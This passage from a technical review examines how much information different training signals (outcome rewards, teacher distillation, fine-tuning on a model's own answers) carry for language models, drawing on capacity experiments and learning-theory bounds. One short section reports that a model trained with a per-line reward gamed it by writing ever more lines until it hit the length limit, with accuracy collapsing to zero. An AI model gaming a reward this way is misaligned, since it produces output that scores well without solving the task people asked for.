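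Full distributions take much more memory to store, however. Storing one teacher log-probability per token takes memory proportional to the number of tokens in the batch, and *OPRD* (2026) notes that storing full distributions multiplies this by the vocabulary size. A common compromise is to score only the $k$ tokens that the student ranks highest and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, which discards the teacher's information about the remaining tokens.

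Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the extra detail is worth having. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* repeated its main comparisons with one sampled token per position instead of the full distribution and found the same patterns. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) tested whether a richer signal would prevent a failure in which the student's answers grow longer and longer. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using 16 tokens per position. On mathematics, the average answer still grew from 1,200 to 4,100 tokens over 200 steps, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 100%. The paper attributes this to reverse-KL training, which scales each token's correction by the student's own probability for it. A token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes therefore gets little correction, even when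 the teacher's probability for it is known exactly. Sixteen tokens only approximate the full vocabulary, but the full-vocabulary gradient contains the same factor.

### What a correct example reveals about right answers

In the online debate that followed Schulman's post, the researcher Ahmad Beirami proposed a count that doesn't include the answer's length. On his count, a correct example carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the student would have produced an acceptable answer itself. The unknown is which answers are acceptable, and the teacher's identity doesn't affect the count.

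The result follows from a simple model. Suppose the student could write any of $M$ answers with equal probability, that $\alpha M$ of them are acceptable, and that the student has no idea which. The example is one of the acceptable answers, chosen at random. Naming it takes $\log_2 M$ bits for someone who doesn't know the acceptable set and $\log_2(\alpha M)$ bits for someone who does. What the example reveals about the set is the difference:

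$$\log_2 M-\log_2(\alpha M)=\log_2\frac1\alpha.$$

In the running example, $\alpha$ is the pass rate of 1/8, so a correct answer reveals 3 bits. At 1 bit per token, the student is choosing among roughly $2^{4000}$ answers, of which $2^{3997}$ are acceptable. Nearly all of the 4,000 bits therefore go into selecting one acceptable answer among the many. The model makes the strong assumption that the student starts out completely ignorant. A student that already has good reason to think the result is 612 learns less than 3 bits when the example confirms it.

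Without a teacher to write a correct example, a student has to find one by sampling, which takes $1/\alpha$ rollouts on average, or 8 here. A trainer who keeps only the successes therefore gets $\alpha\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits per rollout, which is 0.375 at our pass rate of 1/8 and at most 0.53 at any pass rate. The outcome reward provides more at 1/8, 0.54 bits, because this trainer discards the information in the failures.

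The trainer can then fine-tune the student on the one attempt out of eight that succeeded, using each of its 4,000 tokens as a target. This supervision is as dense as a teacher's, but all of its information about right answers came from the checker.

The count of $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ and the sum of KL terms answer different questions, and for a teacher that is always right they fit together exactly. Let $\pi_\theta^{\checkmark}$ be the student's distribution over answers once its wrong ones have been removed. A right answer that has probability $q$ under $\pi_\theta^{\checkmark}$ has probability $\alpha q$ under the student itself, so for whole answers

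$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)=\log_2\frac1\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta^{\checkmark}).$$

The left side equals the expected sum of the per-token terms, which is 400 bits in the example. Of these, 3 bits reflect that the teacher is right, and the other 397 reflect how the teacher's right answers differ from the student's own right answers. If the teacher is just the student with its failures removed, the second term is zero and the total is 3 bits at any length. A separate teacher has its own methods and phrasing, which can show in every line, so its total tends to grow with the length of the answer.

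| Question | Bits in the running example | Grows with length? |
|---|---|---|
| Which exact text did the teacher write? | 4,000 | Yes |
| Which teacher wrote it? | At most 400 | Yes, until the teacher is identified |
| Which answers are acceptable, given one correct example? | 3 | No |
| Is this rollout right? | At most 0.54 on average | No |

Comparing the first row with the last gives a ratio in the thousands, while comparing the last two rows gives about six. Experiments are needed to determine which of these bits help the student solve problems.

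### Estimating the bits from log-probabilities

A few hundred answers are enough for a rough estimate if both models' log-probabilities are available. The steps below assume that the teacher and student use the same vocabulary.

1. Sample answers from the teacher on prompts like those in the training set, using the temperature that will produce the training data. The teacher's log-probabilities in the next step must also refer to that temperature.
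2. Run both models over the answers and record the log-probability that each gives to every token. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* has a few lines of code for this, written for a policy and a reference model. Natural logarithms become bits when divided by 0.693.
3. Average the negative log-probabilities. The student's average is its log loss, the teacher's average estimates its entropy, and the difference estimates the forward KL. Averages of 1.0 and 0.9 bits give 0.1 bits per token.
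4. Add up the difference over each answer, and use the spread between answers to judge the error. Single tokens often give negative differences, so only averages mean anything. If the software can return full distributions, compute the exact KL at each position instead. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this substitution leaves the estimate unbiased and never raises its variance.
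5. Sample answers from the student and grade them to estimate $\alpha$, then compute $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ and the entropy of the verdict. If none of 32 answers to a problem passes, $\alpha$ is probably below 0.09, and a correct example would carry at least 3.5 bits.

The answers in the first step must come from the teacher. If the student writes them, the same subtraction estimates the negative of the reverse KL, which is useful for training but isn't the quantity in the chain-rule derivation.

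The third step requires the teacher's probabilities, which aren't available for text by people or by a model that doesn't disclose them. For such text, Finzi and colleagues estimate the KL by subtracting a stronger model's log loss from the student's on the same text. This estimate is accurate only if the stronger model is close to the true source. Otherwise it is too small on average, by the stronger model's own divergence from the source.

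They also describe a cruder estimate that needs only a single training run on fresh data. For each batch, it subtracts the final model's loss from the loss measured just before the model trained on that batch, then adds up the differences. If the loss averages 0.92 bits per token over 40 million tokens and the final model's loss on them averages 0.90, the estimate is 0.8 million bits, while the total log loss is 36.8 million. In their experiments, this estimate was usually several times larger than the sum of KL terms, but it ranked datasets in much the same order. The KL method typically took two to ten times as long to run.

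## Testing whether more bits mean faster learning

The bit count predicts learning speed best when the task requires every bit of the target. Suppose a model has to memorize a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. A label gives it all 10 bits of the number, so one example is enough. A learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" receives 0.011 bits from its first guess and needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. In the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, 60 training runs on this kind of memorization task matched the prediction.

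Teaching a pretrained model to solve mathematics problems is different because most of the bits in a worked answer don't state the result, and the model may already contain most of the knowledge it needs. Researchers have tested whether more bits mean faster learning here mainly by measuring how small an update can be and by proving how many examples an idealized learner needs.

### Adapter capacity

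LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix $W$ of a model and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W$ is $m\times k$, $B$ is $m\times r$, $A$ is $r\times k$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. An adapter of rank $r$ has $r(m+k)$ trainable parameters per matrix. If a training signal contains more information than the adapter can store, the adapter should fall behind full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. The rank at which this happens roughly indicates how much information the model has to store.

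Thinking Machines looked for this point with ranks from 1 to 512. In supervised training on one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset, high ranks matched full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed the same loss curve for a number of steps that depended on the rank, then learned more slowly. In reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), even rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning.

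By Schulman's count of one bit per answer, the MATH run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, and Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, or almost 19 per answer. The result is therefore as consistent with ten bits per answer as with one. A more precise test would need far more episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million, which at one bit each would nearly fill an adapter of this size.

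The supervised runs are more informative because the low ranks did run out of capacity in them. At 1 bit per token, 6 million bits covers only 1,500 answers of the length in the running example. That estimate applies to memorizing text word for word, not to learning what generalizes. The 2-bit figure also describes how much a network can hold after long training, not how quickly it learns, so a capacity test can support the bit count without supporting a claim about speed.

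Such arguments depend heavily on how many bits each parameter is assumed to store. In his essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Ord compared GPT-4's size with its training data, taking roughly $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens. He counted about 30 bits of storage per parameter and got 3 bits of capacity per token, close to his estimate of the information in each token. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store only 0.2 bits per token and must have discarded most of the signal.

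### Learning with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used adapters far smaller than a rank-1 adapter. The method takes the strongest directions of each weight matrix, recombines them through fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients, which many layers can share. Thirteen coefficients at 16 bits each make an update of 208 bits.

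With this 13-parameter adapter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reportedly rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning (GRPO), and to 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

The starting point of 76% is doubtful, however. A table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. If the model started at 88.2%, its gain would be about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised training would have made it worse. The results on harder tests are more convincing. After training on difficult MATH problems, the model with 13 trained parameters averaged 50.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.3% before training and 55.2% for full fine-tuning. That is about two thirds of the full gain, although the figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models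 come from an earlier paper and may reflect a slightly different setup.

The GSM8K run also shows that a model may need to keep very little of the reward's information. The run used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, which gave 90,000 verdicts carrying at most 90,000 bits. The trained adapter can store 208 bits, or 0.2% of that maximum. A shortage of bits in the outcome reward was therefore not what limited accuracy on this task.

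The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the two methods differed in the source of the training text as well as in supervision density. The supervised runs used the dataset's answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

### Varying rank and reward density together

If denser rewards put more information into a model, training on them should require larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course report, tested this using one training algorithm with three different rewards. The rewards were a checker's score for the final answer, a separate reward model's score for each line of working, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher's score for each token. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which solved 37.5% of the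 test problems before training. Each accuracy below is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Scores per answer | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process | One per line | 46.7% (peak) | 48.3% (peak) |
| Teacher | One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning under all three rewards, within the noise of about 5 points that comes from testing on only 100 problems. Gernitis concluded that the capacity hypothesis is false, but the runs were too short to show that. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 answers per step of at most 1,536 tokens each, or at most 2.5 million teacher scores. If each score carried 0.1 bits, as in the running example, the total would be about 250,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and could store several times that amount, so rank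 1 should be enough according to the bit count too.

The accuracies more directly challenge the idea that denser supervision means faster learning. For the same number of answers, the outcome reward, which gave each answer a single score, raised accuracy by about 15 points, while the densest reward, which scored every token, raised it by about 5. One possible reason is that the teacher's own answers averaged 3,200 tokens, more than twice what the student could write. Another is that training stopped while accuracy was still rising. It may also matter that the teacher rewarded similarity to itself, while the checker rewarded correct answers, which is what the test measured. The report describes a course project with one student model and one task, so it doesn't show how common this result is.

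The line-by-line reward failed for another reason. The algorithm summed the scores of all remaining lines, so writing more lines could earn more credit. Answers grew until they hit the length limit without stating a result, and accuracy fell to zero.

### What a small update can't show

A small update can mean that the signal carried little information, or that the model already had the ability and needed only a small change. Morris and colleagues favour the second explanation for their result, suggesting that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer answers.

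Two of their findings fit this idea. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the gain from full fine-tuning, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same accuracy. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning runs because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

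To distinguish between the two explanations, an experimenter would need a task whose rule is absent from the pretraining data and contains a known number of bits. They could then increase that number and see whether the required rank rises with it. The memorization task meets both conditions, but mathematics benchmarks don't.

### Theorems about showing the steps

Learning theorists avoid the problem of prior knowledge by first stating what the learner knows. They usually study sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

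*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies an unknown deterministic rule that maps a prefix to the next token. Applying the rule $T$ times to a prompt produces $T$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. One learner trains on prompts with their answers, and another trains on prompts with all $T$ tokens. Both are given a class $\mathcal F$ that contains the rule, and both must predict only the answer on new prompts.

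The bounds depend on the size of the class. For a finite class, $\log|\mathcal F|$ examples are enough for either learner, ignoring factors that depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For an infinite class, the bounds use the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every combination of yes-or-no outputs. The learner that sees only answers then needs at most about $T\cdot d$ examples, and the one that sees the steps needs about $d\log T$. The factor $T$ is unavoidable for some classes, where any learner that sees only answers, and fewer than $Td/2$ of them, has an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8.

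Suppose a rule contains a secret key of 4,000 binary digits. Given a prompt that names a position, it writes out the whole key and then repeats the digit at that position as its answer. If the text so far doesn't match the key, it writes 0. The class of such rules, one for each possible key, has VC dimension 1. A learner that sees the full text learns the whole key from one example, while a learner that sees only answers learns at most one new digit per prompt. If the prompts name random positions, the second learner needs about 2,800 examples to bring its error down to 1/4. The bit count is a good guide to learning speed here because every intermediate token determines the answer to some future prompt.

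If the learner already knows that the key is one of eight random strings, each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a few answers are enough to identify it. The full text still identifies the key at once, but this now saves only a few examples instead of thousands. A pretrained model that already tends to use a small number of good methods may be in a similar position.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining factor of $\log T$. For any class with finite VC dimension, a learner that sees the steps needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on length. Without the steps, the number can grow with length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how much the steps help. For a 4,000-token answer, they could be thousands of times more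 useful than the result alone, or hardly more useful.

Related papers change the learner's task. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) requires the learner to reproduce the entire text, and *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts the learner's mistakes as examples arrive one at a time.

### How much the steps distinguish

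Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of the steps directly. Let $h_\star$ be the true rule and $h$ a rival that gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The CoT information is

$$I(\varepsilon)=\min_h\big(-\ln \Pr[h\text{ and }h_\star\text{ agree on both steps and answer}]\big),$$

where the minimum runs over all such rivals. (Strictly it is an infimum.) With answers alone, the number of examples grows as $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures the size of the class. With the steps it grows as $d/I(\varepsilon)$.

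A rival rule that gets 1% of answers wrong has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests on answers alone. If its working or answer differs from the true rule's on 20% of prompts, it has a 33% chance of passing five tests on the full text. Five worked examples are then slightly more likely to rule out the rival than 100 answers without working.

The minimum in the definition matters because it is set by the rival that is hardest to detect. If a rival produces exactly the same working as the true rule and errs only in the final token, the steps don't help to exclude it, however many there are. Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds in terms of the same quantity, and their simulations with simple automata and threshold functions closely matched the predictions. For a practitioner, the useful question is whether wrong methods produce different steps from right ones. Routine algebra that both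 share adds tokens but doesn't help to distinguish them.

### A theorem about scoring the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps $H$. This seems to conflict with the results above.

In their setting the learner has a fixed collection of $n$ attempts. With process supervision, each step has a recorded reward. With outcome supervision, only the total is known. Their method fits a reward model by least squares, choosing step rewards whose sums match the totals. It then passes these estimated step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of order

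$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward models, and the coverage $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the recorded attempts do.

Errors in the step rewards could cancel within each recorded attempt but not under another policy. The proof addresses this by using states that several attempts share. If two different openings lead to the same state, either can precede the same ending, so the errors in both openings can cancel against the error in that ending only if they are nearly equal.

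Text generation weakens this argument, because the state is the whole prefix and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole answers. This coverage can be extremely poor. If $\pi$ gives each of the 4,000 tokens in some answer 1.01 times the probability that the data policy does, $C$ is at least $10^{17}$. But coverage is good for a policy that keeps only the student's right answers from the running example. Each right answer becomes eight times more likely, so $C$ is 8. Outcome rewards therefore look much better in this theory when the student already succeeds fairly often.

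The polynomial factor also matters because, for a fixed error, the bound on $n$ grows as $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps and 64 billion for 4,000. These worst-case guarantees may be far too pessimistic, but they leave plenty of room for dense rewards to help. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a gap of $H/\ln H$ for checking chains of $H$ steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. It reports a measured ratio of 6.7 at 20 steps. The bound of Jia and colleagues allows a gap of that size.

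### Why the theorems are compatible

| Work | What the dense signal provides | Examples needed with the sparse signal | Examples needed with the dense signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | The correct token at every step | Up to about $T\cdot d$ | About $d\log T$ |
| Hanneke and colleagues | The correct token at every step | Constant to linear in $T$, depending on the class | Independent of $T$ |
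| Altabaa and colleagues | The correct working | About $d/\varepsilon$ | About $d/I(\varepsilon)$ |
| Jia and colleagues | A reward for each recorded step | At most a power of $H$ more than with step rewards | Depends mainly on coverage |

The first three works compare a demonstration with a bare answer, while Jia and colleagues compare two ways of scoring existing attempts. A demonstration can reveal steps the learner would never have tried, whereas step scores only evaluate the steps in the data. The coverage condition, which requires the data to already contain good behaviour, accounts for much of this difference. Even in the worst case, the gap in Joshi and colleagues' theorem is proportional to $T$, and therefore polynomial in the length.

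All of these results count the examples needed by a learner that can search its whole class for a rule or reward model that fits. They don't describe gradient descent on a transformer. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Practitioners still have to use those algorithms, so the gap can affect them even if a better method could remove it.

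### The relevance objection

Many people object to the bit count because most of the information in a teacher's text is about wording, while the outcome reward is about success. Ord, Patel and the speculative blog essay on the information-theoretic inefficiency of reinforcement learning made versions of this point. In the running example, only 3 of the 4,000 bits in the teacher's answer are about which answers are acceptable.

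Morris and colleagues describe how this could affect training. Suppose the student starts half its answers with "Let" and half with "We", and the choice makes no difference to success. Policy-gradient training reinforces whichever word happened to start a successful answer, and over many rollouts these changes tend to cancel out. A teacher that always writes "We" keeps pushing the student toward "We" until the student has copied the habit. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised learning needs more capacity because the model has to store irrelevant features as well as useful ones.

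But although the reward bit is relevant, the policy-gradient update built from it is mostly noise until the trainer averages over many answers, because the verdict multiplies the gradient of every token, including irrelevant ones. Suppose now that answers starting with "Let" succeed a quarter of the time and answers starting with "We" never do. The pass rate is still 1/8. With the pass rate as the baseline, the average gradient on the logit for "Let" is 0.06 per rollout, and its standard deviation is 0.15. The signal equals the noise after averaging over about six rollouts, and is ten times larger than the noise after about 600. Every irrelevant choice in those rollouts adds noise of a similar size to its own logit.

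The harm from irrelevant teacher information depends on the model. A student with billions of trainable parameters has enough capacity to copy some phrasing, though it may spend training steps on it. A student with 13 parameters has to use the same few numbers for both wording and problem-solving. Intermediate tokens aren't always about wording, however. In the secret-key example, they contain everything the learner needs. The objection is strongest when the teacher has a distinctive style and the student already knows the method.

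### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

The blog essay's main evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers does worse than policy gradients, even though fine-tuning has a target for every token. It states this only as a general observation. Even if the observation is true, it doesn't compare a dense source of task information with a sparse one, because in both methods the student learns about correctness only from the checker. Keeping only the correct answers also provides less of that information per rollout than using every verdict.

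The two methods are also closer than they look. Let $R$ now be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $S$ the score vector and $p$ the pass rate as before. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid R=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,S]}{p}=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}.$$

The left side is the average direction of fine-tuning on fresh correct answers, and the right side is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. So on any one problem, the two methods push the student in the same direction on average. Both adjust every token of a successful answer, so calling one dense and the other sparse describes how people write the loss.

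Several differences remain, and any of them could make fine-tuning worse:

- **Noise.** Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline and learn from failures. For an irrelevant choice between two equally likely words, the standard deviation of the gradient per rollout is 0.17 with the baseline, at a pass rate of either 1/8 or 7/8. Without it, the figure is 0.18 at 1/8 but 0.47 at 7/8, so discarding failures hurts most once the student usually succeeds.
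- **Old samples.** A trainer may collect correct answers once and fine-tune on them for many steps. After the first update they no longer come from the current student, and the equation stops being exact.
- **Weighting of problems.** If the trainer keeps one correct answer per problem, a problem with a pass rate of 1/8 gets eight times the weight that the plain policy gradient would give it. Keeping every correct answer removes this difference.

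A fair test would vary these features one at a time. If policy gradients still did better with fresh samples and equal weighting, that would show the value of learning from failures and using a baseline, but not that one bit of reward is better than thousands of bits from a teacher.

### Training on a subset of tokens

A cleaner test of density changes only the number of scored tokens and keeps the teacher, the student and the source of the text the same. The DIAL-OPD experiment did this by scoring random subsets of tokens, and a small student reached higher accuracy with 80% of its tokens scored than with all of them.

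Because the subset was random, the tokens it left out were on average as relevant as those it kept. Relevance alone therefore can't explain this result, and something about using all the scores at once must have hurt this student.

To test whether relevance matters, a trainer could compare training on a random subset of tokens with training on an equal number chosen for their likely effect on the result, such as tokens where the student's chance of success changes sharply. If the student learned more from the chosen tokens, the difference would come from which tokens the teacher scored, since the number of scores would be the same.

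## Checking whether teacher-written text covers the student's mistakes

Every count of the teacher's bits so far has used text that the teacher wrote. Suppose the student, working alone on the example problem, writes 7 × 8 = 54 at token 900. A good teacher would almost never write that, so its 4,000 targets don't show the student how to notice and correct the mistake. Off-policy distillation gives dense feedback on the teacher's prefixes, but when the student generates text by itself, it has to continue from its own prefixes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

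### How one mistake can lead to many

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how costly the mismatch can be. They studied imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as steering a car by copying an expert. Assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the student departs from the expert at step $t$ of the expert's own run, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all $N$ steps. The two runs are identical until the first departure. The probability that it comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, and the student can then lose at most 1 on each of the $N-t+1$ steps that are left. Writing $J$ for expected total cost, $\pi_T$ for the expert and $\pi_\theta$ for the student,

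$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_T)\le\sum_{t=1}^{N}\epsilon_t\,(N-t+1)\le N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\epsilon_t=N^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $N$ is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the total error actually grows with the square of the length.

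With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound allows 1,000 mistakes, which is every step. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a mistake, the student | Expected mistakes in 100 steps | Expected mistakes in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Is back on track at the next step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 4.7 | 284 |
| Stays wrong to the end | 4.9 | 368 |
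| Bound $N^2\epsilon$ | 10 | 1,000 |

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and it also requires that the student can lose points at every step. A mathematics answer with an outcome reward can lose only 1 point in total, so the expected loss is at most the probability of any departure from the teacher's text, which is at most $N\epsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a quadratic bound for reasoning distillation, measured by the total variation distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole texts. That bound is looser than necessary, because this distance can't exceed the sum of the per-step distances on the teacher's prefixes. Many departures are also harmless, such as writing "We" where the teacher would have written "Let".

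### DAgger and the linear bound

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train the student on the situations it reaches. The first round is ordinary imitation of the expert's runs. In each later round, the student does the task itself, and the expert labels each step with the action it would have taken. The trainer adds these labels to the dataset and retrains the student on everything collected so far. At the end, the trainer keeps the version of the student that does best on validation runs.

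The analysis measures the error rate $\epsilon$ on the student's own runs. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a policy that follows the student for $t$ steps and then the expert. Going from $\pi_{1:t-1}$ to $\pi_{1:t}$ changes who acts at step $t$ only, so it adds at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree there. Adding up the changes gives

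$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]\le uN\epsilon.$$

If a mistake costs one step and no more, then $u=1$ and the example allows one mistake in 1,000 steps.

DAgger avoids error that grows with the square of $N$ only if the expert can answer queries during training and recover from the student's mistakes. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $N$, and the error can again grow quadratically. Some student in the class must also have a low error rate across all the situations that the successive students reached. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uN$, and language-model training doesn't satisfy these assumptions.

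In text generation, the teacher can't delete the student's tokens, so it has to correct the error in what it writes next. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's approach to language models by having the teacher supervise text the student wrote. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, caution that DAgger's analysis leaves open whether the teacher is reliable on prefixes that contain the student's errors and whether the student can learn from it.

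### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can avoid compounding errors. This is easiest to see by counting whole texts. If a candidate rule departs from a deterministic teacher somewhere in 1% of texts, the chance that it matches the teacher on 1,000 independent demonstrations is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, whether the texts have 10 tokens or 10,000. The error rate stays at 1% when the student writes its own prefixes, because a deterministic student that reproduces 99% of the teacher's texts also follows the teacher in 99% of its own.

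Let $\Pi$ be the set of rules that the student could learn, $m$ the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that minimises the log loss falls short of a deterministic teacher's expected reward by at most

$$\frac{8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the length $N$ because it limits the share of whole texts that contain a departure, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. For longer texts to stay within the same limit, the chance of a first departure at each step has to be lower.

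The bound is too weak to predict how many demonstrations a real model needs. If every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate rule, the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 90 billion demonstrations. For a teacher that samples its tokens at random, the bound on the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ apart from smaller terms, but it still doesn't depend on the length. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about $\Pi$, no method that queries the expert on the student's runs can improve on these guarantees in general.

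Several conditions have to hold, and the last one in this table is the hardest to meet for a small student copying a large teacher:

| Condition | Small language model copying a large one |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the log loss | Yes, though real training only gets close to the minimum |
| The total reward has a fixed range at any length | Yes, for a right-or-wrong result |
| The same parameters serve every step | Yes, for a transformer, but longer tasks may need a more complex rule |
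| Demonstrations are independent samples of the teacher's behaviour on the kind of prompts used in testing | Roughly, if the training prompts resemble the test prompts |
| The student can represent the teacher's policy exactly | Probably not |

Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert in their experiments so that the last condition would hold. Lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps made little difference for a simulated walking robot and helped slightly in an Atari game. In a language task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex rule, and the expert's weights did grow with sequence length.

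*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the student can't represent the teacher, such as distillation into a weaker model. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole texts, which runs from 0 to 2. In some problems, the best possible student is at distance $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training picks one at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text. If the best possible distance is 0.0001, the trained student's distance on 4,000-token answers could be about 0.4, ignoring constant factors. The accuracy lost is at most the square root of the distance, so the best student would lose at most 1 percentage point, while the trained one could lose as many as 63.

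They also show that any training objective that adds up token losses has this worst-case growth, even if it queries the expert on the student's own runs. Student-written text therefore can't fully make up for a student being too small. It can still help when the teacher does things the student doesn't need to copy. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is random in a very complicated way, but the second move can correct any first move. Plain imitation needs many examples to learn the first move, whereas DAgger needs only a few to learn the correction. The teacher's phrasing in a mathematics answer may likewise be something the student doesn't need to copy.

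### Evidence on who should write the text

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Lu extrapolated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts in total. On-policy distillation from the same checkpoint reached 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four samples each. Better coverage of the student's mistakes may not explain all of this large reduction in prompts, because the teacher also changed from QwQ-32B to Qwen3-8B, and the training loss changed too.

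*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* separates these factors by independently varying who writes the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate. It tests Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on scientific, medical and arithmetic reasoning. With forward KL, performance was strong and stable whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Reverse KL was more sensitive and worked better on student-written text. On harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, student-written text helped with both losses, though the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The result on harder puzzles fits the coverage explanation, because a student is most likely to write something the teacher's text doesn't cover when the puzzle is hard.

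A trainer who uses student-written text may not need to keep replacing it. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested 17 teacher–student pairs, with models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Sampling answers from the student once, before training, and reusing them throughout often gave better results on competition mathematics than sampling new answers as the student improved. One round of collection may therefore cover enough of the student's mistakes, although DAgger's theory requires many rounds.

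Other methods start from teacher-written text and add only a little from the student. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that students trained on teacher text often write answers longer or shorter than the training examples and may reach unexpected states that lead to wrong answers. After the usual fine-tuning, it adds a light phase of training on mixed student and teacher text. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the student attempts a task, the teacher corrects the first error, and the student is fine-tuned on the corrected attempts.

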